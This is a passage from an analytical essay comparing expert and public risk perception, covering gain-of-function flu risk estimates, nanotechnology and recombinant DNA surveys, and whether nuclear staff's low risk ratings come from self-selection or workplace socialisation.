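His more general defence was that he knew of no recorded release in over a century of flu research, even from times when laboratories took few precautions. Some scientists attribute a 1977 flu epidemic to a laboratory, but he did not accept that it showed a virus had escaped from a modern secure facility. Natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, so he thought the next one was far more likely to come from nature.

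Fouchier's figure is hard to believe as an estimate of the whole risk, for the reason John Holdren gave about reactor safety analyses. If there is even a one in 1,000 chance that the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates is right, the risk is at least 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in 10 million per laboratory-year, which is more than 3,000 times the upper end of Fouchier's range. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate may well be too high for a laboratory like his, because it rests on four bacterial infections in ordinary laboratories and does not account for better safeguards.

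An outside assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific fell between these estimates. It put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in all such American research at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. If, for illustration, ten laboratories did this work, the chance for each would be between one in 500,000 and one in 10,000. The upper end of that range equals Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure, and the lower end is more than 60,000 times the upper end of Fouchier's range.

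The survey on the origin of COVID-19 gives a rough idea of whether other virologists share Fouchier's confidence. If natural pandemics come every 30 years, and a laboratory accident has an 8 per cent chance of causing the next pandemic, laboratory pandemics would occur at a yearly rate of

(1 ÷ 30) × (0.08 ÷ 0.92) ≈ 0.003,

or about once in 345 years. The epidemiologists' 21 per cent gives about once in 113 years. There are several thousand high-containment laboratories in the world, and if 3,000 of them each had a risk of one in 33 billion a year, they would cause a pandemic about once in 11 million years. The virologists in the survey evidently did not think that laboratories in general were as safe as that. Fouchier did not claim that they were, since his figures depended on his own laboratory's precautions, and he wanted others to adopt comparable ones before doing this research.

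On this evidence, virologists as a group were about three times as optimistic as epidemiologists, while the estimates in the published dispute differed by a factor of 40 million. Fouchier and his critics were far from typical of their professions. Fouchier worked in the field and disclosed funding for it and a patent on a related technique. Lipsitch and Inglesby had written in support of the funding moratorium, so both sides had a position to defend when they made their calculations.

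### The virologists' defence and US policy

The US government lifted its funding pause in December 2017 and began to review risky proposals case by case. After COVID-19, the dispute widened to virology as a whole. In the commentary *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues, 2023), 156 virologists argued that the benefits of gain-of-function research on dangerous pathogens often far outweigh "the theoretical risks". They said that most virology could not make a virus more likely to cause a pandemic, and that the rare experiments with that potential were already under strict oversight. They agreed that some experiments are too risky to do, but wanted scientists with relevant expertise, rather than legislators, to decide which ones, under the general oversight of Congress. Speck, Mackenzie and colleagues (2023) soon published a statement in support.

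The word "theoretical" suggests that the signers thought the risk was small, but the commentary gives no probabilities, and its purpose was to influence Congress. Like the 2014 petitions, it shows what organised virologists were willing to say in public. A virologist who privately feared an accident would have had good reason not to sign, and perhaps not to object publicly either.

The biologist David Bahry replied in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* (2023) that the commentary defended risky experiments by pointing to safe ones. The commentary's table of useful gain-of-function work included vaccines, cancer treatments, drought-resistant plants and better batteries. None of the experiments in the table that created or strengthened a potential pandemic virus had led to a product approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Bahry thought the strongest argument for the risky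 experiments was that basic knowledge can have unforeseen uses, and that virologists should say so openly. He also thought many scientists had dismissed a laboratory origin of COVID-19 too early, and that denying this damaged public trust.

The breadth of the term would make any future survey hard to interpret. When asked how dangerous "gain-of-function research" is, a virologist may think of a weakened virus that carries a vaccine, while someone who has followed the news may think of an engineered bird flu. Their ratings could differ greatly even if they agreed about every experiment. Lipsitch and Inglesby, who wanted a moratorium, also wrote that almost all research on dangerous pathogens poses little or no risk of a pandemic.

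Who should judge the risk depends partly on whether practitioners see it accurately. Goodrum and colleagues trusted relevant expertise, while Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no personal stake to direct the assessment, as in peer review. An assessor with no stake but little laboratory experience may miss ways accidents happen and ways staff prevent them.

In 2025 the US government further reduced virologists' say over gain-of-function research. New federal rules for overseeing such research were due to take effect on 6 May. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China. The order also paused funding for such work in the United States until officials revised or replaced the rules, which they had 120 days to do. Institutions that break the terms can lose federal life-science grants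 for up to five years.

The order defines the research by whether it makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, and lists the outcomes of concern. It sets no accident probability above which the government would refuse funding, so even an agreed estimate of the risk would not by itself determine which experiments may go ahead. The order also gives virologists a stronger financial reason to describe their work as safe, or as something other than gain-of-function research. Any survey of their views under such rules would need the anonymity that the COVID-19 origin survey offered.

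## Nanotechnology scientists and others who worry more than the public

Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials roughly 1 to 100 nanometres in size (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Materials can behave differently at that scale. A silver spoon is harmless, for example, but silver nanoparticles kill bacteria, and some manufacturers have put them in food containers. In 2007, American nanotechnology scientists were more worried than the public about some of the field's dangers.

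### The American survey

*Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (2007), by Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, compares a telephone survey of 1,015 American adults with a postal survey of 363 nanotechnology scientists and engineers, using identically worded questions. The scientists and engineers were practitioners, drawn from a list of about 1,000 frequently cited authors in the field.

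The questionnaire named seven possible effects of nanotechnology. The public was more worried than the scientists about five of them: loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, job losses and self-replicating robots. The scientists were more worried about the other two, pollution and new health problems. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists*, 20 per cent of the scientists and 15 per cent of the public were concerned about pollution, while more than 30 per cent of the scientists and 20 per cent of the public were concerned about health.

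The practitioner gap was therefore about −5 points for pollution and −10 or slightly more for health. The pollution result is borderline, since a difference of about 4.7 points is needed for statistical significance with samples of this size. The health result is much firmer, although most of the scientists did not share the health concern. The scientists also expected more benefits than the public. In a later paper, *Value Predispositions, Mass Media, and Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology* (2011), Ho, Scheufele and Corley reported that the public saw more risk in nanotechnology overall than experts did.

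Scheufele attributed the scientists' concern to uncertainty: "The research hasn't been done." Scientists and officials had been arguing about this gap for some time, and in 2006 two British academies had called for more research. After one campaign group asked the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate silver nanoparticles, two retailers removed the word "nanotechnology" from their descriptions of products that contained them, but few members of the public noticed.

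The news media mostly presented nanotechnology as progress and rarely mentioned health risks, according to *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, a review by Besley (2010). In *The slings and arrows of communication on nanotechnology* (2009), Simons, Zimmer and colleagues argue that people saw little risk because they had no vivid, frightening images of what could go wrong.

The Swedish nuclear-waste experts had played down the hazards of their own technology, whereas the American scientists were most worried about what their own materials might do to people's health. They may have worried because they knew how little testing anyone had done. But this worry also did little harm to their interests, because the obvious response to untested materials is more research. *Attitudinal gaps* reports that lay people were more likely than experts to support regulating academic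 nanotechnology, so the scientists seem to have been less keen on rules for their own laboratories.

### Swiss and Australian surveys that found the opposite

In the same year, *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, by Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007), reported the usual pattern in Switzerland. In the study, 375 lay people and 46 experts read short scenarios describing 20 uses of nanotechnology and rated each on a five-point scale. The experts rated the risks much lower than the lay people did, both overall and for each category of use, according to Nanowerk's *Trust will be a key factor in the public's acceptance of nanotechnology* (2007).

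The two surveys asked different questions, and the same scientist could consistently give a worried answer to one and a calm answer to the other. Suppose a scientist thinks that each of 20 applications has a 2 per cent chance of causing a new health problem, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33 per cent.

A nanotechnology scientist could rate every application as low risk, as the Swiss experts tended to, and still agree that nanotechnology may lead to new health problems. Lay people are likely to worry more about specific applications than about nanotechnology in general. The general term brings little to mind, but they can easily imagine and dislike nanotechnology in food packaging or ammunition, two of the Swiss scenarios.

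An Australian survey supports this explanation. For *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders* (2015), Capon, Gillespie and colleagues telephoned 1,355 members of the public and 301 nanotechnology academics in 2013. Interviewers told everyone that more than 1,000 products, including some food containers, cosmetics and sunscreens, contained manufactured nanomaterials, then asked whether the materials were a risk.

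| Survey and question | Public | Nanotechnology scientists |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2007: more pollution | 15% | 20% |
| United States, 2007: new health problems | 20% | More than 30% |
| Australia, 2013: risk to my health | 65.7% | 26.7% |
| Australia, 2013: risk in food | 84.8% | 55.4% |
| Australia, 2013: risk in cosmetics and sunscreens | 72.2% | 39.5% |
| Australia, 2013: risk in medicines | 70.8% | 32.6% |
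| Australia, 2013: risk in tennis racquets and computers | 39.6% | 6.8% |

The Australian and American scientists gave similar answers about health, but the public's figure was more than three times as high in Australia as in the United States. American scientists therefore worried more than the public mainly because the public worried little.

Many Americans may have had no opinion. In 2007, 42 per cent of respondents to an annual American poll that Besley cites had heard nothing about nanotechnology. If none of these people agreed that it might harm health, the 20 per cent who did agree made up

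0.20 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 34 per cent

of those who had heard of it, which is about the same as the scientists' share. This is an extreme assumption, but it shows that the reversal could have come partly from people who had no view. Capon and colleagues left "don't know" answers out of their percentages, but this does not explain their result. Counting everyone they interviewed, about 59 per cent of the public and 24 per cent of the academics saw a risk to their health.

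Differences between countries may also have contributed. Scheufele and colleagues mention a culture of technological optimism in the United States, while Europeans had recently been through a bitter dispute over genetically modified food. Swiss lay people rated genetically modified tomatoes as riskier than any of the nanotechnology applications.

The choice of experts matters too. The Swiss study had only 46, apparently recruited at a single European conference. *Scientists versus Regulators* (2014) shows how much nanotechnology experts can differ. In 2010, Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues asked 404 American and Canadian experts whether the benefits of nanotechnology would outweigh its risks.

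| Group | Benefits greatly outweigh risks | Benefits somewhat or greatly outweigh risks | Don't know | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and engineers who develop nanomaterials | 61% | 81% | 11% | 89% |
| Scientists who study their effects on health and the environment | 44% | 66% | 16% | 60% |
| Government scientists and regulators | 28% | 58% | 23% | 65% |

The developers were the most confident group and saw the least risk. Beaudrie and colleagues chose them in much the same way as Scheufele and colleagues chose their 363 scientists, who worried more than the American public. Those scientists were therefore probably among the less worried experts in the field, and toxicologists would presumably have worried even more.

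Some of the difference between the groups is probably due to sex, since nearly nine in ten developers were men. Only 16 per cent of the developers replied, about half the rate of the other two groups, so those with strong opinions may have been overrepresented.

Employers' interests may have produced an even larger difference among practitioners. Of the 20 Australian business respondents who gave an opinion, only one saw a risk to health. In a survey by Siegrist's team, 65 per cent of companies that made or used nanomaterials said they did not assess the risks of nanoparticles. Twenty people are too few for a firm conclusion, but neither result suggests that companies were more worried than the public.

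### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

Surveys about biotechnology show the usual pattern, with the public more worried than experts. Savadori and Rumiati (2004), in *Expert and public perception of risk from biotechnology*, report that the public rated every application as riskier than experts did, though both groups thought food applications riskier than medical ones. In Sweden, Sjöberg (2004), in *Gene Technology in the eyes of the public and experts*, found that the public rated genetically modified food the worst of 18 technologies. In Austria, 71 per cent of the public but only 14 per cent of experts at the national food safety agency, AGES, considered such food a probable health risk, according to Food Safety News' *Austrian risk survey assesses food concerns* (2025). The AGES experts assess food and do not develop crops, so they are outside experts rather than practitioners.

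Biologists were the first to worry about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. They learned to make it in the early 1970s, thirty years before Savadori and Rumiati's study. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who also worked on tumour viruses, objected in 1971, and Berg postponed the experiment.

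In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

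The evidence in this case is public statements, and eleven signatures do not show what the average molecular biologist thought. Nobody had asked the public, most of whom had presumably never heard of the technique. Warnings from staff at AI companies call for the same caution. But the letter is unusual evidence of concern because several of the signers did such experiments themselves and asked their own field to stop. The flu researchers who paused their work in 2012, by contrast, did so only after outside critics objected.

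The public then grew more worried while biologists grew less so. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some of the research at its universities. By the end of the decade, after several years without a known accident, many biologists thought they had exaggerated the danger, and the US government was relaxing its rules. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter.

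### Hazards that experts do not make

Experts also worry more than the public about some hazards that they study or treat but do not help produce. They are outside experts on these hazards rather than practitioners. With climate change, for example, the practitioners would be people who run oil fields and coal power stations.

Climate scientists tried to draw attention to global warming throughout the 1970s and most of the 1980s, but in 1986 only two in five Americans in one poll had heard or read about it. A 1987 EPA report, summarised in Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, described public concern as low about global warming and high about chemical waste. Worry about the climate rose after the American drought of 1988. *Comparing perceptions of risk* compares a list of priorities from the EPA's scientific advisers with a March 1990 poll. The scientists listed climate change but not hazardous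 waste sites, while 66 per cent of the public called the waste sites very serious and 48 per cent said the same of climate change.

A list of priorities and a poll use different scales, so comparing them cannot show how much the two groups' concern differed. The comparison does suggest that scientists and the public worried about different things, with the scientists more concerned about less visible hazards.

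The evidence on antibiotic resistance is also indirect. Smith and Buchan (2023), in *Skewed perception of personal behaviour as a contributor to antibiotic resistance*, found that respondents underestimated both current and predicted deaths from resistant bacteria. The study compared the public's answers with published estimates, not with doctors' judgments.

Infection control specialists disagree about the danger of antimicrobial resistance. In *Risk perception of the antimicrobial resistance by infection control specialists in Europe*, 149 hospital specialists each rated the risk in five imaginary cases. Their agreement across countries was only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Specialists in hospitals with many resistant infections saw less risk than those in hospitals with few. Habituation could explain this, but staff who see such infections often may also be better at containing them, and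 a hospital that has had none has more to lose from its first case.

The best survey evidence concerns smoking and drinking, which Sjoberg reports experts consider riskier than the public does. Fromm sent a survey to 639 Swedish risk professionals. Lifestyle risks were among those that respondents most often said society neglected, and radiation was the category they most often said it over-emphasised.

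Among the professionals Fromm surveyed, 12 per cent named risks in their own field as neglected and none as over-emphasised, while 18 per cent named some as over-emphasised and none as neglected. Over a third of the 18 per cent were radiation experts. Most respondents belonged to neither group, so professionals do not all play down the hazards they work on.

### When insiders raise the alarm first

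| Case | Who worried more | Evidence | Public awareness | Did the experts make the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology and health, United States, 2007 | Scientists | Same survey question | Low | Yes |
| Nanotechnology and health, Australia, 2013 | Public | Same survey question | Mixed, and interviewers gave a description | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Some of the scientists | Public letter | Very low | Yes |
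| Genetically modified food, Austria | Public | Survey | High | No |
| Climate change, 1980s | Scientists, probably | Reports and polls | Low at first | No |
| Smoking and alcohol | Experts | Surveys | High | No |

Creating a hazard does not determine whether experts worry about it more or less than the public does. Nanotechnology scientists and molecular biologists worried about their own work, while Austrian food experts saw little danger in crops that other people had developed. Within a field, however, creating the hazard does seem to affect how much experts worry, since the North American developers of nanomaterials were calmer than the people who studied or regulated them. Pollack's objection to Berg's experiment fits this pattern. The first warning may often come from someone close enough to an experiment to understand it but with no stake in doing it.

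Low public awareness and scarce media coverage are common in cases where experts worry more than the public, but smoking shows that this pattern can occur without them. They don't guarantee it either. Thirty per cent of the Australian public had no familiarity with nanotechnology, and these people saw more risk than those who knew it better. Low awareness mainly makes people's answers depend on what the interviewer has just said. If the interviewer mentions food and sunscreen, the public may quickly become more worried than the scientists.

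Experts in nanotechnology, recombinant DNA and early climate science may have worried more than the public because they saw uncertainties that outsiders couldn't. That explanation doesn't fit smoking, where experts worry because the evidence is so strong. Gain-of-function research also involves uncertainty, yet virologists appear to be less worried about it than epidemiologists are.

In all the cases where experts worried more than the public, the hazard did not frighten the public much, either because few people had heard of it or because it was a familiar pleasure. Even moderate concern among experts could therefore exceed the public's. Food Safety News reports that Austrian non-experts tend to underestimate risks that are voluntary or have delayed effects, and to overestimate those that are new, unnatural or often in the news.

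Practitioners are therefore most likely to raise the alarm first when a technology is new, the danger lies in technical details and nobody has yet collected the data that would reassure them. It probably also helps if the remedy would disrupt their work little. The 1974 letter called for a temporary halt to two kinds of experiment and let biologists continue all their other work, while nanotechnology scientists could call for more research. By contrast, nuclear engineers who thought waste disposal unsafe would be questioning the future of their whole industry.

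This period may not last long, because publicity makes the public more worried and years without an accident make practitioners less so. The public would then be more worried than practitioners, as it usually is. The gap can also narrow because the public adopts the experts' view. In *Perception of food-related risks*, experts rated an unbalanced diet as the greatest food risk in both 2009 and 2018. Consumers put environmental contaminants first in 2009 but agreed with the experts by 2018.

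## Recruits and experienced staff: separating self-selection from socialisation

Biologists grew calmer about recombinant DNA within a few years of the 1974 letter. A survey in 1980 could have shown that they were calm, but not why. Some may have changed their minds, some worried biologists may have moved to other work, and students who disliked the idea may have stayed out of the field. Most surveys of practitioners have this weakness because the researchers questioned current staff only once.

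### One gap, several histories

Suppose that the public rates the danger of a plant at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the experienced staff rate it at 3, so the practitioner gap is 2. Suppose also that somebody asked the staff the same question just before they started work. There were 100 recruits, half of whom rated the danger at 3 and half at 5, so they averaged 4. Since then, 25 of the more worried recruits have left. If nobody had changed their mind, the remaining 75 would average

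(50 × 3 + 25 × 5) ÷ 75 ≈ 3.67.

They actually average 3, so the gap of 2 splits into

entry: 5 − 4 = 1

exit: 4 − 3.67 = 0.33

change of view: 3.67 − 3 = 0.67

Half of the gap existed before recruits started work, a sixth arose because worried people left, and a third arose because people who stayed changed their minds. The last third includes workplace socialisation, but also habituation and learning how the plant works.

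Very different histories could have produced the same two averages.

| Plant | Recruits' average | Who left | Change among those who stayed | Entry | Exit | Change of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Nobody | None | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | Nobody | Down by 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 4 | All 50 who rated it 5 | None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D (the example) | 4 | 25 of those who rated it 5 | Down by 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

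A survey of current staff could not distinguish these plants, but the staff's low risk ratings deserve different amounts of trust. At plant A, staff formed their views before working there, so an outsider can learn little about the plant from those views. At plant B, 100 people who began with the public's opinion all became calmer, either because they learned something or because the plant's culture influenced them. The same ambiguity affects the gap between industry and university toxicologists, and the virologists' and immunologists' support for existing safeguards in the 2014 petitions.

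Comparing new recruits with experienced staff in a single survey is cheap and helps a little. In the example, it would find averages of 4 and 3. This isolates the effect of who enters the field, but the remaining difference of 1 would combine the effects of people leaving and people changing their views. The comparison also assumes that today's recruits resemble the people who joined 20 years ago. If the older staff had averaged 3.5 when they were hired, perhaps because the field then attracted more enthusiasts, half of the difference of 1 would have existed from the start.

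Even the full calculation leaves out what happened to the people who left. Suppose the 25 leavers had become more worried, moving from 5 to 6 before they resigned. The average change among all 100 recruits would then be

(75 × −0.67 + 25 × 1) ÷ 100 ≈ −0.25,

which is much smaller than the fall of 0.67 among those who stayed.

### Views before the first job

A 1991 study by Drottz-Sjöberg and Sjöberg provides the best evidence that future nuclear staff differ from other people before they are hired. They asked 380 Swedish high-school students about their attitude to nuclear power and had them rate nuclear and other risks. Students specialising in technology or economics worried least about nuclear risks and had the most favourable attitudes to nuclear power. Girls usually gave higher risk ratings than boys, but line of study made more difference than sex. Drottz-Sjöberg and Sjöberg suggested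 that the industry would recruit its future experts from groups that already saw little nuclear risk as teenagers.

The economics students had presumably learned little about reactors, so technical knowledge is unlikely to explain why they were calm. A generally favourable view of industry might explain it, and a young engineer could bring the same view to a first job. The students who did not worry also trusted the people in charge and stressed the advanced knowledge and skill behind the technology. At the Finnish plant, staff who trusted top management saw less danger, and some of them may have arrived with that trust.

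Only a few of the 380 students can have ended up working at a nuclear plant. The students were also 18 or 19 and had probably been on their chosen courses for a couple of years, long enough for teachers and classmates to influence them. The study therefore shows that the differences existed before employment, but they may have developed during training.

The students, especially the boys, also rated nuclear risks lower than a national sample of mostly adults. If researchers compared 22-year-old recruits with the whole public, some of the gap already present at entry would therefore be due to age and sex. A better comparison would be with people of the same age and sex who had taken other jobs.

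People may also enter dangerous work because they mind danger less, however likely they think harm is. DeLeire and Levy (2004), in *Worker Sorting and the Risk of Death on the Job*, tested this by using family structure as a stand-in for willingness to trade safety for pay. They modelled how workers chose occupations based on injury risk and other features. Among both men and women, single parents avoided risky occupations most. Differences in the risk of death between occupations explained about a quarter of the separation of men and women into different jobs.

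Self-selection by risk tolerance doesn't necessarily lower risk ratings, because two people can agree on the odds and still differ over whether to take the job. But it may lower them indirectly by filling dangerous jobs with men, who tend to give lower ratings.

Self-selection lowers risk ratings even without persuasion by employers, because people who think a job is safer are more willing to take it. Chikitani (2021), in *Uncertainty over Fatality Risks and the Value of Statistical Life*, argues that when nobody knows the exact danger of a job, the people who take it will tend to be optimists. Suppose a job kills 2 workers in 10,000 each year, and three applicants estimate the figure at 1, 2 and 3. If the wage is high enough only for those who estimate 2 or less, the first two take the job. Their average estimate is 1.5, a quarter below the true figure, although the average across all three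 applicants was correct.

### New employees in the Belgian nuclear sector

If recruits already saw risks as experienced staff do, that would be evidence for self-selection. Perko, Adam and Stassen (*The differences in perception of radiological risks*, 2015) looked for this in personal interviews from a survey series run by the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre. They compared how four groups saw the risks of medical X-rays and of an accident at a nuclear installation.

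| Group | Risk rated higher |
|---|---|
| Public without experience of radiological risks | Nuclear accident |
| Public with such experience | No significant difference |
| New employees in the nuclear sector | Medical X-rays |
| Professionally exposed staff in the nuclear sector | Medical X-rays |

The new employees already ranked the two risks the same way experienced staff did. If years at work had taught the staff this ranking, the new employees' answers should have been closer to the public's. However, an engineering degree or a first course in radiation protection might have been enough to teach them the ranking before or soon after they were hired.

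The same ranking can also hide a large change. If recruits rated an accident at 4 and X-rays at 4.5, while experienced staff gave 3 and 4.5, both groups would put X-rays first even though the experienced staff were much calmer about accidents. A small sample of recruits makes such changes easy to miss. A related Belgian study, *Radiation risk perception*, covered 332 exposed people. If 50 people in a sample of that size were new, and their ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the smallest significant difference between new and experienced staff would be

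1.96 × 1 × √(1/50 + 1/282) ≈ 0.30 points.

Perko and colleagues also used linear regression to find out what explained the ratings. This method treats each person's rating as a sum of separate influences:

perceived risk = a + b₁ × experience + b₂ × knowledge + b₃ × confidence in authorities + … + error

The other variables were attitude to nuclear energy, trust in the management of nuclear installations, sex and age. Each variable's *b* is the difference in rating between people who differ by one unit on that variable but are alike on the others. Experience with radiation was important, and people with more of it gave lower ratings.

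This result may partly reflect who enters the field, as well as how the work changes them, because people who fear radiation avoid jobs that involve it. The controls can't fully separate these explanations without a measure of what people believed before their first contact with radiation. They may also hide some of the workplace's influence. If working at a plant makes people trust its managers, and trust lowers their risk ratings, a model that holds trust constant leaves this influence out of the estimated effect of experience.

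A thesis with the same title and the same four groups, *The differences in perception of radiological risks* (2013), identified confidence in the authorities as an important variable, with more confident people seeing less risk. Nuclear staff probably have more experience and more confidence than other people. When two variables rise together like this, a small change in the model can shift the estimated effect from one to the other.

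The best hint in the Belgian data that contact itself has an effect comes from members of the public with experience of radiological risks. They did not work in the nuclear sector, so self-selection into the industry cannot easily explain why their ranking fell between the public's and the staff's. However, some of them may have gained their experience because they were less afraid to begin with.

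### Comparing people by years of service

Several surveys compare people who have done the same work for different lengths of time. In *Perception of low dose radiation risks among radiation researchers in Korea*, scientists with more years of experience saw less risk in using radiation for research, as did those who used it more often. After hearing a brief news item about radiation, researchers with less than a year's experience thought exposure in research very dangerous, but those with 11 years or more did not. *Risk Perception and Occupational Accidents*, a study of 221 Brazilian petrol-station workers, also found that newer workers perceived more risks.

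*Risk Communication as a Tool for Training Apprentice Welders* reports the opposite pattern among 161 apprentice welders in the same part of Brazil. Apprentices with more welding experience identified more physical hazards, such as heat, with a correlation of 0.20. But identifying a hazard is different from judging how dangerous it is. An experienced welder can probably list more ways of getting hurt than a beginner can and still think the work is safer than the beginner does.

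Habituation could explain the Korean and petrol-station results, but so could selective exit. Korean scientists who found radiation frightening in their first year could have changed fields before reaching the 11 years' experience of the calm group.

### How economists studied their own students

Economists have had a similar argument about themselves. Economics students often behave more selfishly than other students in experiments, either because the courses teach selfishness or because selfish people choose economics. *Does studying economics inhibit cooperation*, by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, presented preliminary evidence that exposure to the economic model of self-interest encourages selfish behaviour. Later researchers had repeated records of the same people, which researchers on risk perception mostly lack.

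Every semester, students at the University of Zurich had to decide whether to give 7 francs to a loan fund for needy students and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. *Political Economists Are Neither Selfish nor Indoctrinated* (Frey and Meier, 2001) analysed 96,783 of these decisions by 28,586 students. Economics students gave to at least one fund in 61.8 per cent of cases, and other students in 68.7 per cent. According to Quartz's *Economics is making us greedier*, 71 per cent of new economics students gave something before their first lecture, compared with 75 per cent of other new students.

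The gap was therefore 4 points at entry and about 7 points overall, so the 3-point difference looks like an effect of the courses. When Frey and Meier compared students at different stages of the degree, reaching the second stage also seemed to make economics students less generous than others at that stage. But many students fail the exam that leads to the second stage, so the two stages don't contain the same people. Selective exit causes the same problem in surveys of staff.

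Frey and Meier compared each student only with the same student at other times. A student who gave in the second semester and refused in the sixth counts as evidence of change, but a generous student who drops out does not. Students who always made the same choice provide no information in this comparison, and excluding them left 7,129 people. Among these, neither another semester of economics nor reaching a later stage of the degree reduced giving compared with other students. The apparent effect of the courses had come from differences between the people at each stage.

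A second method uses a control group. Girardi (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative*, describes a study at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in which 207 students took the same survey at the start and end of a semester. Some were studying microeconomics and the others nutrition. The effect of the economics course is

(economics students' end − start) − (nutrition students' end − start),

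which removes both the differences that existed at the start and any changes that affected everyone that semester. The economics students began with a much more favourable opinion of markets and were slightly more conservative and less generous, but over the semester the two groups changed by similar amounts. The possible exception was a restrictive statement about immigration, which the economics students came to oppose less.

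*Selection or indoctrination* (Bauman and Rose, 2011) found evidence of both selection and socialisation in student donations at the University of Washington. Economics majors gave less from the start, and economics courses did not change this, but the courses did reduce donations by students majoring in other subjects. If nuclear training works similarly, a course on radiation might change the views of a newly hired accountant more than those of an engineer who has liked reactors since school.

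Goossens and Méon, in *The impact of studying economics, and other disciplines*, asked first-year and final-year students whether everyone in a voluntary trade benefits from it. Economics and business students agreed more than other students did, and the difference was larger in the final year. Final-year students in the same subject also held more similar views than first-year students did. Socialisation would produce these results, but so could sceptical students dropping out or changing subject.

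Nuclear training may change people more than economics courses do, because a risk rating is partly a judgment about facts. A trainee who learns how small most occupational doses are has a reason to lower their rating. Giving 7 francs to a needy student is a matter of generosity, and nothing in microeconomics shows that generosity is a mistake. The economics studies are therefore more useful for designing a study of nuclear staff than for predicting its result.

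### Students during radiation training

The nearest equivalent to these studies in radiation concerns health workers. The review *Radiation-Related Fear, Risk Perception, and Occupational Responses Among Healthcare Workers* describes a study by Cao and colleagues that followed people through training. Trainees' fear of radiation fell after the coursework and again after they had observed the work on site, while their interest in the work and their intention to make a career of it rose.

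The rise in career intentions makes socialisation harder to distinguish from self-selection. Suppose a course makes students less afraid and some of them then apply for jobs with radiation. A researcher who surveyed them on their first day at work would find them calm and count this as an entry effect, although training had reduced their fear a year or two earlier. As with the offshore workers, people may also become less afraid without changing their estimate of how likely harm is.

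Training does not always reassure people. In the same review, Japanese dental students saw less risk in X-rays after a course, while Indonesian dental students saw more. *Educational experiences associated with cold- and hot-run practical training*, a study of students learning to handle radioactive sources, found that practice with live sources was associated with greater awareness of radiation risk than practice without them. A student who spills a radioactive liquid during live practice has to clean up the contamination.

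The way teachers present a dose may also matter. In another study from the review, 31 nurses learned about radiation through "chest-equivalent dose", and 40 learned through sieverts, the standard unit of radiation dose. The chest-equivalent group's knowledge improved more and their anxiety fell further. The researchers did not assign the nurses to the groups at random. They also tested them only immediately after the lesson, so they could not show whether the effect lasted.

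### Who quits, and when

Economists who study dangerous jobs have long thought that workers learn about danger after they are hired and that some then leave. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, by Viscusi and O'Connor, reached this conclusion, and *Worker Learning and Compensating Differentials* (Viscusi and Moore, 1991) modelled it. In the model, a recruit starts a risky job with some estimate of the chance of injury, lowers it after a year without injury and raises it after an accident. Only workers who have had an accident may quit, so those who remain are disproportionately the ones who have been lucky so far.

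Viscusi and Moore tested the model on 857 American workers. They inferred from patterns of quitting how much workers valued insurance against injury, and found that experienced workers would give up more pay for it than new ones. This suggests that workers become more aware of the danger over time, which is the opposite of habituation. But Viscusi and Moore had death rates for each industry and state, not the workers' own estimates of the risk.

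Other studies confirm that perceived danger makes people leave. Robinson reports in *Worker Responses to Occupational Risk of Cancer* that workers exposed to health hazards were more likely to quit than comparable workers, whether he measured exposure by a cancer risk index or by the workers' own perceptions.

*Effects of Hazard Warning on Workers' Attitudes and Risk-Taking Behavior* reports that workers outside the West also had stronger intentions to quit when they perceived more danger.

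Chikitani used Brazilian employment records to compare workers who had lost a colleague to a work-related death with workers who had lost one to a cause unrelated to the job. Both groups had suffered grief and disruption, but only the first had learned something about the danger of the work. In the year of a work-related death, surviving colleagues in the same occupation and workplace were 1.29 percentage points more likely to quit, an increase of 16 per cent. Those who had been there for at least three years were no more likely to quit.

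Chikitani suggests that experienced workers already had a good idea of the danger, so they learned little from one death. But the workers most likely to react may have left in their first three years. Chikitani tested one version of this objection, that the people who stay mind danger less, and found that the pattern of wages did not support it. Chikitani still called the learning explanation tentative.

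The effect on average ratings would be small in any case. Suppose 100 workers rate the danger at 4 on average, and a death causes an extra 1.29 of them to leave, all of whom rate it at 7. The average among the rest falls to

(400 − 1.29 × 7) ÷ 98.71 ≈ 3.96.

One accident therefore removes too few people to create much of a practitioner gap. Selective exit can matter only if worried people leave faster than their colleagues for years, as in the example of the 100 recruits.

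### Which cause has more support, and what would settle it

For nuclear power, self-selection currently has more support than socialisation. The Swedish students differed before they had jobs, and the Belgian recruits already ranked risks as their experienced colleagues did. The evidence that views change after hiring comes mostly from comparisons of different people, which selective exit could distort, so the size of the change is uncertain but not necessarily small. There is good evidence that danger makes some workers quit, but little on whether worried nuclear staff quit often enough to affect the average view.

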